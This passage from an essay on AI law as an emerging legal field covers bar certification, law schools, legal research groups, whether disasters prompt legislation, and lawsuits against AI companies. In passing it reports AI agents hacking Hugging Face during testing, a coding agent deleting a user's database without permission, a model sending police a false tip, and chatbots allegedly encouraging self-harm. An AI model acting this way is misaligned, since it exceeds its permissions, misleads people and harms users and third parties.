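California certifies legal specialists in 11 areas (State Bar of California's *Legal Specialization*). These include admiralty, franchise law and legal malpractice, and privacy will be added in January (State Bar of California's *Certified Family Law Specialist FAQ*, 2025). Arizona has ten areas (State Bar of Arizona's *Legal Specialization*). The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order 2025-26* (2025) dates eight of them to 1995 or earlier, and administrative law to 2020. An Arizona lawyer can now be certified in administrative law but not in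 environmental law.

Lawyers Mutual, an insurer of lawyers, lists trademark, utilities and privacy law among North Carolina's specialty areas. Texas reached 27 areas when its state board added aviation and insurance, according to the Texas Bar Blog's *Texas Board of Legal Specialization announces new specialty areas* (2023). The board describes its programme as the largest of any state. It also certifies lawyers in oil, gas and mineral law, and its 2018 additions included property owners' associations (Herzik, *TBLS accepting certification applications for 2018*, 2018). According to the Texas Bar Blog, Texas was the first state to certify specialists in legislative and campaign law.

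The National Board of Trial Advocacy's *Certifying Organizations* (2019) lists twelve state programmes. Florida's entry has 20 areas, including antitrust and aviation. Only New Mexico's includes environmental law, which it lists with natural resources and federal Indian law. That entry was already out of date, because the New Mexico Supreme Court had withdrawn the programme's rules at the end of 2018 (annotations to the court's *Rules of Legal Specialization*). The state bar now runs a replacement, in which a new specialty usually begins with a proposal from interested lawyers or a bar section (State Bar of New Mexico, *Become a Certified Specialist in New Mexico*).

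Bar certification is close to useless as a predictor of new specialties because it comes late or not at all. Environmental law has had federal statutes, casebooks and its own law reporter for more than half a century, yet almost no state has certified anyone in it. Privacy law got a certificate only 48 years after its first federal statute on a data industry.

One likely reason is who hires the lawyers. Most of the certified areas serve people who need a lawyer once or twice in their lives, because of a divorce, a criminal charge or an injury at work. They have no good way to judge skill, so a certificate helps them. A chemical company with a pollution permit has its own lawyers to choose outside counsel. This explanation fits family and criminal law, which most of the state programmes offer, but it doesn't fit franchise law and admiralty very well.

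A new certificate also depends on people who want it enough to organise it. The Florida Bar's *BLSE Policies 200 Series* (2025) directs staff to poll the relevant bar sections about any proposed area, and the bar monitors existing areas that have fewer than 75 members. Small numbers are normal at the start. Moore & Van Allen's *McGinnis NC State Bar Certified Specialist in Privacy and Data Security* (2018) announced that the firm's lawyer Karin McGinnis was among nine people with North Carolina's new privacy certificate. She also sat on the committee for the specialty.

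A certificate could also arrive too early to be informative, because the thresholds for creating one are low. The State Bar of New Mexico asks for signatures from 50 lawyers who support a new area, whether or not they practise in it, and from 15 who want the certificate themselves. If New Mexico certified AI lawyers next year, outsiders would learn that at least 15 lawyers had wanted the certificate, but not whether AI companies owed anyone a safety duty.

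Stricter certification programmes have a built-in delay. California normally requires five years of continuous practice, with at least a quarter of the lawyer's work in the specialty. Even if the bar already offered an AI specialty, a lawyer who began practising AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 could not meet that requirement before late 2027.

### The work that AI lawyers do

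The name "AI law" is used both for the law that applies to AI systems and the companies that make or use them, and for lawyers' own use of AI tools. The latter is growing quickly for reasons unrelated to legal duties on AI companies. BU Law's *Boston University School of Law To Launch Certificate in AI* describes a certificate, beginning in fall 2026, in which students learn over three years to draft complaints and motions with tools such as Harvey and Claude. The school cites an ABA survey in which the share of law firms using AI tools rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. The certificate teaches skills for practising any kind of law, much as earlier students learned to use legal databases.

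Emory's law school in Atlanta is starting a concentration in the 2026–27 academic year that mainly teaches the law that applies to AI. Emory Law's *AI and the Law concentration launches Fall 2026* (2026) names five faculty advisers, whose subjects are copyright, work, health care, statistics and innovation. One of them, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, writes on his website that students need 12 credits from courses on AI, privacy and technology, and intellectual property (Sag, in *Emory Law’s New AI & Law Concentration*).

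Sag lists ten relevant courses for the year. None has "safety" in its title, though "Current Issues in Law and AI" may well cover it. He says that if he had to finish in one year, he would take 13 credits, nine of them in Copyright Law, Genetics & the Law, and a general privacy course. Two more would come from AI and Legal Writing, which sounds closer to Boston's subject. A student following this plan could spend two credits on a course about the law of AI itself.

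Students learn copyright and privacy law as whole subjects, then apply them to AI. This is a sensible plan for a future lawyer at a technology company, and Easterbrook would have little to object to. The pioneers of environmental law, by contrast, taught their subject as one that needed new rules.

The University of St. Thomas offers a similar concentration, which requires 12 credits, at least six of them from a list of core courses, and appears on the student's transcript (St. Thomas Law's *Law, Artificial Intelligence & Evolving Technologies*). In September 2026, the dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, said it would probably offer an AI certificate. According to Law360's *Berkeley Plans AI Certificate Program For Law Students*, the dean said that AI affects everything from intellectual property to the First Amendment and can't be taught in isolated classes.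 The same point could also be an argument against offering a certificate.

Berkeley also runs the Chief Privacy Officer Program, a course for senior lawyers and privacy managers that combines AI governance with technology regulation and data compliance. It matches California's new privacy specialty (National Jurist's *Berkeley Law launches program aligned with California’s new privacy law specialization*). The IAPP has similarly added a certificate in AI governance to its privacy exams. Some compliance staff whose jobs privacy law created are therefore taking on AI as an extension of their work. They know how to run assessments and keep records, which suits procedural duties, but they are less obviously prepared to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

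The most visible marker of a specialty among practising lawyers is a directory category. *The Best Lawyers in America*, which relies on lawyers' assessments of one another, added Artificial Intelligence Law as a practice area in its 2026 edition. Such a category is much easier to get than a bar certificate. Best Lawyers also has categories for environmental, biotechnology and cannabis law.

The Best Lawyers directory's description of AI law fits Joseph Sommer's distinction between a legal practice and a body of doctrine. In *Defining the Legal Future of AI*, an article on the directory's website, Verta (2025) says that AI law is a meeting point of several disciplines and that no single statute defines it. Verta interviewed two of the first lawyers in the category. Dannon Allbee, a patent lawyer in Denver, hears from clients who want to know which parts of an AI system they can patent. A.J.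 Bahou, in Nashville, advises companies on whether employees should let AI record and transcribe meetings, since an opponent in a lawsuit may demand to see the transcripts.

Allbee and Bahou each came close to discussing safety once. Allbee said it was crucial to decide who is liable when a self-driving car makes a consequential decision. Bahou mentioned a coding agent that had deleted a user's database without permission. He proposed a contract requiring the seller to test the tool regularly before the customer uses it. A court would enforce such a clause, so private contracts can require testing that no statute yet requires. But the clause protects the customer who negotiated the contract, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had not signed one.

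Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, lawyers at Goodwin, describe this kind of practice more fully in an IAPP essay written about two years after ChatGPT appeared. They write that AI lawyers handle the purchase of companies whose main asset is a model, negotiate licences for training data, manage risks from a client's suppliers, and write policies for employees who use chatbots. Because so many existing statutes apply, they conclude that "every law is AI law". They mention frontier models once, in a list of subjects on which states had started to legislate.

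Charkoudian and Tene compare AI law with privacy law twenty years earlier, when Europe had one general statute and the United States had many narrow ones. The comparison is fair for legislation but less exact for the profession. Privacy officers organised when the FTC was already enforcing privacy promises, while AI lawyers have set up their practices before any regulator has penalised a company under a frontier AI statute. AI lawyers earn their income from deals, data and copyright, as internet lawyers once did.

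Both accounts, however, predate the duties in California's SB 53. Charkoudian and Tene wrote well before it passed, and Verta's interviews appeared in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed it. Lawyers may have more safety work now, particularly after California's suit against OpenAI.

### The lawyers who work on safety itself

The group that most resembles the founders of environmental law works mainly outside law firms. It is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with offices in Washington and Cambridge, England. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the group to Harvard Law School in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez started the Legal Priorities Project to find the most important subjects for legal research. They considered pandemics, the design of institutions and other subjects before deciding that AI mattered most and that too few people were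 studying it rigorously.

LawAI now has three teams, which cover American policy, EU law and long-range ideas such as designing AI systems that obey the law. The EU team works on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and on the code of practice that explains them. LawAI also runs fellowships for students and established lawyers, and says that former fellows hold senior jobs in the US government, the EU's AI Office and leading AI companies. Law professors run the Center for Law and AI Risk, which has similar interests.

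These organisations fit Tarlock's account. The Legal Priorities Project began six years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in 2025, a much longer lead than the Environmental Law Institute had over NEPA. The project's founders also chose the subject because they thought existing law was not ready. It is harder to establish how much these organisations have contributed to the duties. LawAI says it has "significantly shaped" how the EU is putting its rules into practice, but it is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

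Citizen suits gave conservation groups a reason to employ litigators, who won rulings that defined environmental duties. LawAI and its allies cannot bring such suits under the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which only the attorneys general can enforce. Lawyers who want to enforce these laws have no client unless a state employs them.

There are also few clients on the defence side. Only a handful of companies count as large frontier developers, and all of them can afford their own legal departments. A breach-notice law, by contrast, applies to almost any business that keeps customers' records, so nearly every large firm needs someone who understands it. Even if courts settled every question about SB 53 next year, the act might support only a small group of specialists, plus some auditors once the Illinois rules take effect in 2028. The EU's postponed duties on high-risk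 systems will cover many more companies, including employers that screen applicants with AI and lenders that score borrowers. If duties do create specialists, most of the new ones will probably work on hiring software and credit decisions.

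## What starts the process, and technologies that never got a field

Specialists clearly won new duties only in environmental law, so something else must usually start the process. It may be a disaster, a test case or a planned campaign. Disasters are the popular explanation. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the American drug law of 1938, calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. For example, Upton Sinclair's novel about meat-packing, *The Jungle*, eased the way for the food law of 1906. But people often credit a disaster for work that a campaign did.

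### What a triggering event would have to do

A triggering event is a case, accident or scandal that people credit with starting a field or a statute. It was a cause only if, without it, the field or statute would have come much later, taken a different form or never existed. This can't be tested directly, but it helps to ask whether the statute was already in progress, whether similar events at other times or places led to nothing, and who used the event to push for change.

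The 1969 Cuyahoga River fire probably did little to cause the Clean Water Act of 1972, but it gave people who already wanted such a law a good illustration. The river, covered in oil and debris, caught fire in Cleveland that June and burned for about half an hour. It had burned about a dozen times since the 1860s, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage without leading to any federal law. In 1969 Congress was already working on environmental bills, including the one that became NEPA. Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, took reporters to the river the day after the fire, and *Time* magazine ran the story with a photograph of the 1952 fire.

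The Prodigy ruling of 1995 passes the test more easily, because Cox and Wyden wrote their bill in response to it. Even so, the ruling led to a law only with their help and a large telecommunications bill that was about to pass. In 1999 an English judge reached a somewhat similar result, letting a physicist sue the internet provider Demon over a forged message it had failed to remove, but Parliament did not respond with an immunity like Section 230.

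In privacy law, the ChoicePoint scandal of 2005 led many states to copy California's breach-notice law. Criminals had got into ChoicePoint's files in much the same way in 2002, but hardly anyone heard about it because California's law was not yet in force. The law's reporting requirement had therefore helped create the scandal. Several committees in Congress wrote competing bills in response, but none became law.

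No accident started biotechnology law. The closest thing to a trigger was the newspaper story from which Cambridge's mayor learned about Harvard's planned laboratory. The University of Michigan had a similar argument over its own laboratories that year, and its regents voted to go ahead. Cambridge, by contrast, had a mayor who enjoyed fighting Harvard, and Harvard biologists who publicly opposed the laboratory.

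### Research on whether disasters speed up regulation

Political scientists call these "focusing events" because they draw attention to a problem that people had ignored. Birkland points out in *Disasters, Focusing Events, and Sociolegal Studies* that lawyers have studied them much less.

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested the idea on five disasters: the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He collected 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, 15 of them on bills tied to one of the disasters. He then compared members' votes on the disaster bills with the same members' votes on other environmental bills. On average, they were 5.4 percentage points less likely to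 take the environmentalists' side on the disaster bills.

Kahn attributes this to a change in the bills. Members who sponsored disaster bills had voted with environmentalists 73% of the time over their careers, against 57% for sponsors of other bills, so they probably proposed more than their colleagues would accept. Once Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, the gap almost disappeared. Love Canal was an exception. Members were 15 points more likely to support the bills that followed it, and in 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste. Members were 27 points less likely to vote with environmentalists on the Chernobyl bills.

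This is good evidence that disasters don't reliably change legislators' minds, but weaker evidence that they don't produce laws. Kahn used votes from an environmental group's scorecard, which mostly leaves out one-sided votes, and a disaster may work by making a vote one-sided. The House and Senate had been deadlocked over liability for oil spills since 1975, but after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, the House passed a bill on it by 375 to 5.

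Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, scored how 1,864 state legislators in six states voted on gun bills between 2011 and 2022. They compared legislators whose districts had a mass shooting with those whose districts did not. Across 28 shootings, they found no average change in votes and no change in how many gun bills the legislators wrote or co-sponsored. But the five California legislators they interviewed mostly said they had responded, for example by bringing bills they would not otherwise have brought. Gun policy divides Americans by party far more than AI does, so the voting results may be a poor guide to AI. The interviews are more useful here because they suggest that legislators' own accounts of what moved them are unreliable.

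Comparisons between countries point the same way. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) looked at 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on preventing disasters. Countries that suffered unusually many or unusually severe floods, storms and other hazards between 2007 and 2011 did not improve their policies more than other countries over the next four years. *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) found that four European countries hit by exceptional storms in 1990 passed fewer laws to limit climate change over the following decade than their neighbours. The paper suggests that repairs and flood defences took the money and attention. But the average was only about 0.3 laws per country, so the result depends on a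 handful of laws.

### A fast response and a missing one

An average effect near zero can hide a few large ones, and one of the largest was on American drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. That September and October the medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

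FDA inspectors recovered nearly all the remaining medicine, but they could seize it only because it was called an "elixir". An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency could accuse the company of mislabelling it. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no power to act.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, less than nine months after doctors first reported the deaths. It imposed a substantive duty on companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

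The bill that became this law had already been in Congress for five years when the deaths occurred, according to FDA's *Part II*, a history on the agency's website. Campaigners had shown that legal products were hurting people. The FDA's travelling collection of these products, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors", included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed people slowly. None of this was enough to pass the bill. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, then used the deaths to argue for a stronger law. The deaths therefore sped up a bill that was nearly ready, and led Congress to add its most important duty, in the section on new drugs.

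Both accounts come from the FDA, which gained power from the act and has reason to like the story, but the dates support them. Although the drug law followed a disaster, Congress could pass it quickly in 1938 without much haste because people had been arguing over the text for years. Haste is a common worry with such laws. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* reports the view of two scholars of regulation, Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, that reforms after disasters are often hasty and can even lead to new calamities.

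The Equifax breach had the opposite result. In September 2017 Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, announced that hackers had taken Social Security numbers and other personal details. The breach affected about 147 million people, and Equifax had failed to fix a software flaw that the government had warned about months earlier. The chief executive left, congressional committees held hearings and members introduced bills. A 2018 act that mostly loosened banking rules made credit freezes free. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states under existing laws. Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy or breach-notice law.

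Members of Congress had bills ready in both cases. But by 1937, Ballentine writes, they had resolved most of the arguments over the drug bill. In 2017 they still disagreed about whether a federal privacy law should override state laws, and whether victims should be able to sue. A disaster gives legislators a reason to hurry but doesn't settle such disputes. Unlike the parents of 1937, most of Equifax's victims could not point to any loss, and nearly every state already required companies to report breaches.

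### Aviation, nuclear power and nanotechnology

Environmental, internet, privacy and biotechnology law are a biased sample, because people study them as legal fields only after lawyers have built them. If newspapers report a scandal about a technology every two years, every statute on that technology will have a scandal in the preceding two years, whether or not the scandal mattered. A fair test of whether scandals start new fields also has to count the scandals that didn't lead to new law and the technologies that never got their own field.

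Congress regulated aviation early, passing the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew. The act told the Department of Commerce to inspect aircraft and license pilots. Congress had been considering bills to regulate flying for years, and much of the industry wanted licences because frequent crashes frightened off passengers and insurers. After a navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, broke up in a storm in September 1925, killing 14 people, President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board that recommended federal support for civil aviation. A legal specialty grew up around the statute. A journal of air law began in 1930, and Florida and Texas now certify aviation lawyers.

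Congress passed a licensing statute for nuclear power before the industry existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on the materials for a bomb, and a 1954 act let private companies run reactors only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The bombing of Hiroshima was an obvious trigger. But the government had also invented the technology and wanted to keep it secret, so Congress was regulating something already under federal control.

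Later accidents changed nuclear law less than one might expect. A 1957 act capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. Kahn found 129 House members who voted on raising the cap in 1975 and again in 1987, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Between the two votes, 25 of them moved against raising it and only five moved in favour.

Some campaigners wanted to go much further than licences and put aviation, and later atomic energy, under international control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews Waqar Zaidi's history of these plans. Governments did not adopt the plans even after the Second World War and two atomic bombs, though they did accept more modest international oversight.

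Nanotechnology, which makes and uses materials measured in billionths of a metre, is the clearest example of a technology that never got its own legal field. In the 2000s it was the subject of many law review articles and had its own journal, *Nanotechnology Law & Business*. Congress passed a nanotechnology act in 2003, but it funded research and imposed no safety duties on companies. In 2008 the EPA asked companies to report voluntarily on their materials, and few did. In 2017 it required them to report once, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

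Nanotechnology even had a possible triggering event. In 2006 about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. German authorities then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. Later that year the city of Berkeley, California, made companies disclose the nanomaterials they handled, much as Cambridge had regulated DNA laboratories, but few places followed.

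Nanotechnology seems to differ from aviation and nuclear power in two ways. An inspector can find an aircraft or a reactor, but "nano" describes a size and covers sunscreens, car tyres and computer chips, whose risks have little in common. Someone powerful also wanted licences for aviation and nuclear power, whereas nanotechnology companies were content with existing agencies.

Chesterman doubts that AI resembles nuclear energy. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that only some countries have, while "AI" is a vague term for a technology that has many uses and is hard to contain. This argument is right about AI in general but less convincing for frontier models, because only a few companies train them and legislators could define them by a numerical threshold.

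### The events behind the AI laws

An expert report can also lead to a statute without an accident happening first. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, a British government committee recommended licensing the work and banning research on embryos more than 14 days old. Parliament did both in 1990. Chesterman cautions that these limits were easier to agree on because fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose.

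California's SB 53 had a similar origin. When Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that it "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the most advanced models, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. He then asked a group of researchers to recommend a policy. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the group published its final report in June. The California Legislature names the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source.

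The findings at the start of the act, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention no accident. The legislature cited the researchers' report and testimony at its own hearings, and said that advanced AI could help with hacking or biological attacks, or could escape control. It also found that the large companies had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) adds the federal government's failure to pass a sensible AI policy as a reason to act.

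The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act did cite events, but none was the kind of catastrophe the act is meant to prevent. A release on the New York State Senate's website mentions that people had used American models for surveillance in China and for scams run from Cambodia. It also quotes OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. Bores (2025), a sponsor, also argued that governments had acted too late on financial markets, data privacy and social media. Those failures supplied part of the argument for the act that an AI disaster might have supplied.

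Governor Hochul's reasons for narrowing the bill were also unrelated to events. She wrote in her approval message that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). She also had a model to follow, since Newsom had offered California's law as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Illinois enacted its law in the same month that OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, but bills usually take months to reach a governor, so the hack cannot have prompted that one.

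Narrower AI laws, which protect individuals from a particular harm, followed events with identifiable victims.

| Law | Date | Events that its supporters cited |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images, including AI fakes, on request | Signed May 2025 | Fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, among them Elliston Berry of Texas |
| California SB 53, on frontier models | Signed September 2025 | None; an expert report and hearing testimony |
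| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Signed October 2025 | Suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, including Sewell Setzer of Florida |
| New York RAISE Act, on frontier models | Signed December 2025 | Surveillance, scams and cybercrime that used American models; OpenAI's biological warning |
| EU ban on nudification apps | In force since December 2026 | Sexualised images of real women and children that xAI's chatbot Grok made for users in the winter of 2025–26 |

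Legislators' explanations need checking, as the gun study showed. The explanation for the EU ban is the best supported. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the Grok scandal peaked, mainly to delay and simplify existing duties. Apps that undressed people in photographs had existed since at least 2019 without leading to a European ban. After the scandal, members of the European Parliament called for one, and negotiators added it to the Omnibus, which was already under negotiation. Congress had similarly strengthened its stalled drug bill in 1938.

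A sympathetic victim doesn't guarantee a strict law. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a tougher bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. SB 243 mostly requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. SB 53, whose supporters had no victim to cite, also replaced a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed.

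The Hugging Face hack is the event most likely to get credit for a future frontier AI law. But Congress was already considering bills when it happened, and so far California's attorney general has used it the most, by suing under older law. The Senate draft came out two months after the hack, but its sponsors still have to settle whether it would preempt state law, a question that has divided Congress on privacy for years.

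## Whether existing law can carry AI safety without new statutes

While Congress argues over whether a federal AI law should override state ones, bereaved families, attorneys general and campaign groups are suing AI companies under laws not written for AI. Their cases let us apply Ruhl and Salzman's model, in which a new legal field forms when an old one's assumptions fail. Negligence, product liability, consumer protection and criminal law rest on different assumptions, and AI strains some of them much more than others.

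### Negligence

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen, and somebody is hurt as a result. The rule depends on a person having made the careless decision. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it looked as if nobody had decided on the break-in or could have foreseen it.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that OpenAI was careless before the attack, when it chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks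 for nearly a decade. He is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, but a negligence plaintiff could make the same argument. AI companies have published so many warnings about their own technology that they would struggle to argue that a danger they had listed was unforeseeable.

OpenAI might answer that its precautions were normal for the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions in the prompt (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Courts don't have to accept that defense. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. The court said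 a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The rule is harder to apply when a user commits the crime. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts seldom make one person responsible for stopping another's crime. One exception is a 1976 ruling by California's supreme court that a therapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company is not a therapist, but it may be able to learn of such a danger because it keeps users' conversations and can search them.

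Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for an anonymous woman, tries negligent entrustment, a claim that lawyers normally use against someone who lends a car to an unfit driver. The woman says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot fed his delusions. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6 (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so complying took little effort, but the order still imposed a specific, enforceable duty.

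Negligence law works least well for purely financial losses. A gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, and local businesses sued over lost customers. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected the claims because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. A cyberattack by AI agents that closed banks for a week would mostly cause losses of this kind.

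### Product liability

Strict product liability makes a company pay for injuries from a defective design even if the company was careful. It assumes that there is a product and that a court can compare its design with a safer one. Courts have been wary of treating words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the text of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as a product, although two readers who had relied on it needed liver transplants.

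Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. Garcia had also sued Google, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Because the terms are private, lawyers can't use them to tell clients what to change, as privacy lawyers could with the FTC's settlements.

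Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes strict liability and negligence claims, each for defective design and failure to warn, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The family's lawyer, quoted by Metz in Bloomberg, said OpenAI argued in its defence, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more in October.

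Whether OpenAI is liable to these families was still undecided on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). The one federal ruling in a related case is procedural. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, also blames ChatGPT, and in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause its suit while the state case over the mother's death went on (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

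The families will probably find it hardest to prove that the chatbot caused the death, since courts have often treated suicide as the victim's own independent act. Showing that a safer design was possible may be easier, because OpenAI added parental controls after the Raines sued, and California lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases use such later changes as evidence. Both are difficult questions of fact, but lawyers have argued similar ones in cases about cars and medicines for decades.

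Strict product liability would probably not cover the attack on Hugging Face. It applies to things a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was still experimenting with the models involved. For the same reason, it would not cover a disaster during training or internal testing.

### Consumer protection and public nuisance

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts.

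The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that they are copying New Mexico's case against Meta, where the state argued that Meta had called its platforms safe for children while knowing they weren't. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million in other relief. The consumer protection theory avoids much of the families' problem with causation, because the wrong is the false statement. It assumes that the company misled a consumer, such as a parent who believed ChatGPT was safe for a teenager.

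This theory fits laboratory accidents much less well. The states cite the hacks by OpenAI's agents as evidence that the company misled people about its safety testing, and Idaho wrote of a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That would be a substantive AI safety duty, stricter than anything in the three state frontier laws. A court is unlikely to impose such a duty on this theory, because a judge can remedy a false claim about safety by ordering the company to stop making the claim.

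Public nuisance fits Bonta's case better. Unlike the landowners in *Boomer*, an attorney general can sue on behalf of the public and ask for an order to end the danger. Judges disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

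Four nonprofits have gone further and asked a court to stop the most advanced AI development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on November 12 with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It lists incidents involving companies besides OpenAI, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

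| Suit | Main legal theory | What a judge has decided | What the company would owe if it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI | Product liability, negligence | Most claims could proceed; then settled | Private terms |
| Raine and the grouped cases | Product liability, negligence | One court will manage them; liability undecided | Damages, and in practice a safer design for users at risk of suicide |
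| Soelberg's estate | Product liability, negligence | May proceed alongside the state case | The same |
| The anonymous woman's suit | Negligent entrustment, negligence, product liability | Temporary order on one account | To cut off users it knows to be dangerous |
| Florida | Deceptive practices, negligence, nuisance | No reported ruling on the merits | Not to call ChatGPT safe if it isn't; limits on using children's data |
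| Eight states | Consumer protection | No reported ruling on the merits | Penalties, changes to ChatGPT |
| California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | No reported ruling on the merits | Penalties, safeguards for testing |
| Four nonprofits | Unfair competition | No reported ruling on the merits | To stop some frontier development |

### Criminal law

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind. The federal law against hacking, for example, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI is reported to have intended the attack on Hugging Face, and a court cannot convict an AI agent. Existing law still covers someone who deliberately uses an agent to steal, so it is strained only when no person intended the result.

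In such cases prosecutors tend to charge the person most directly involved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

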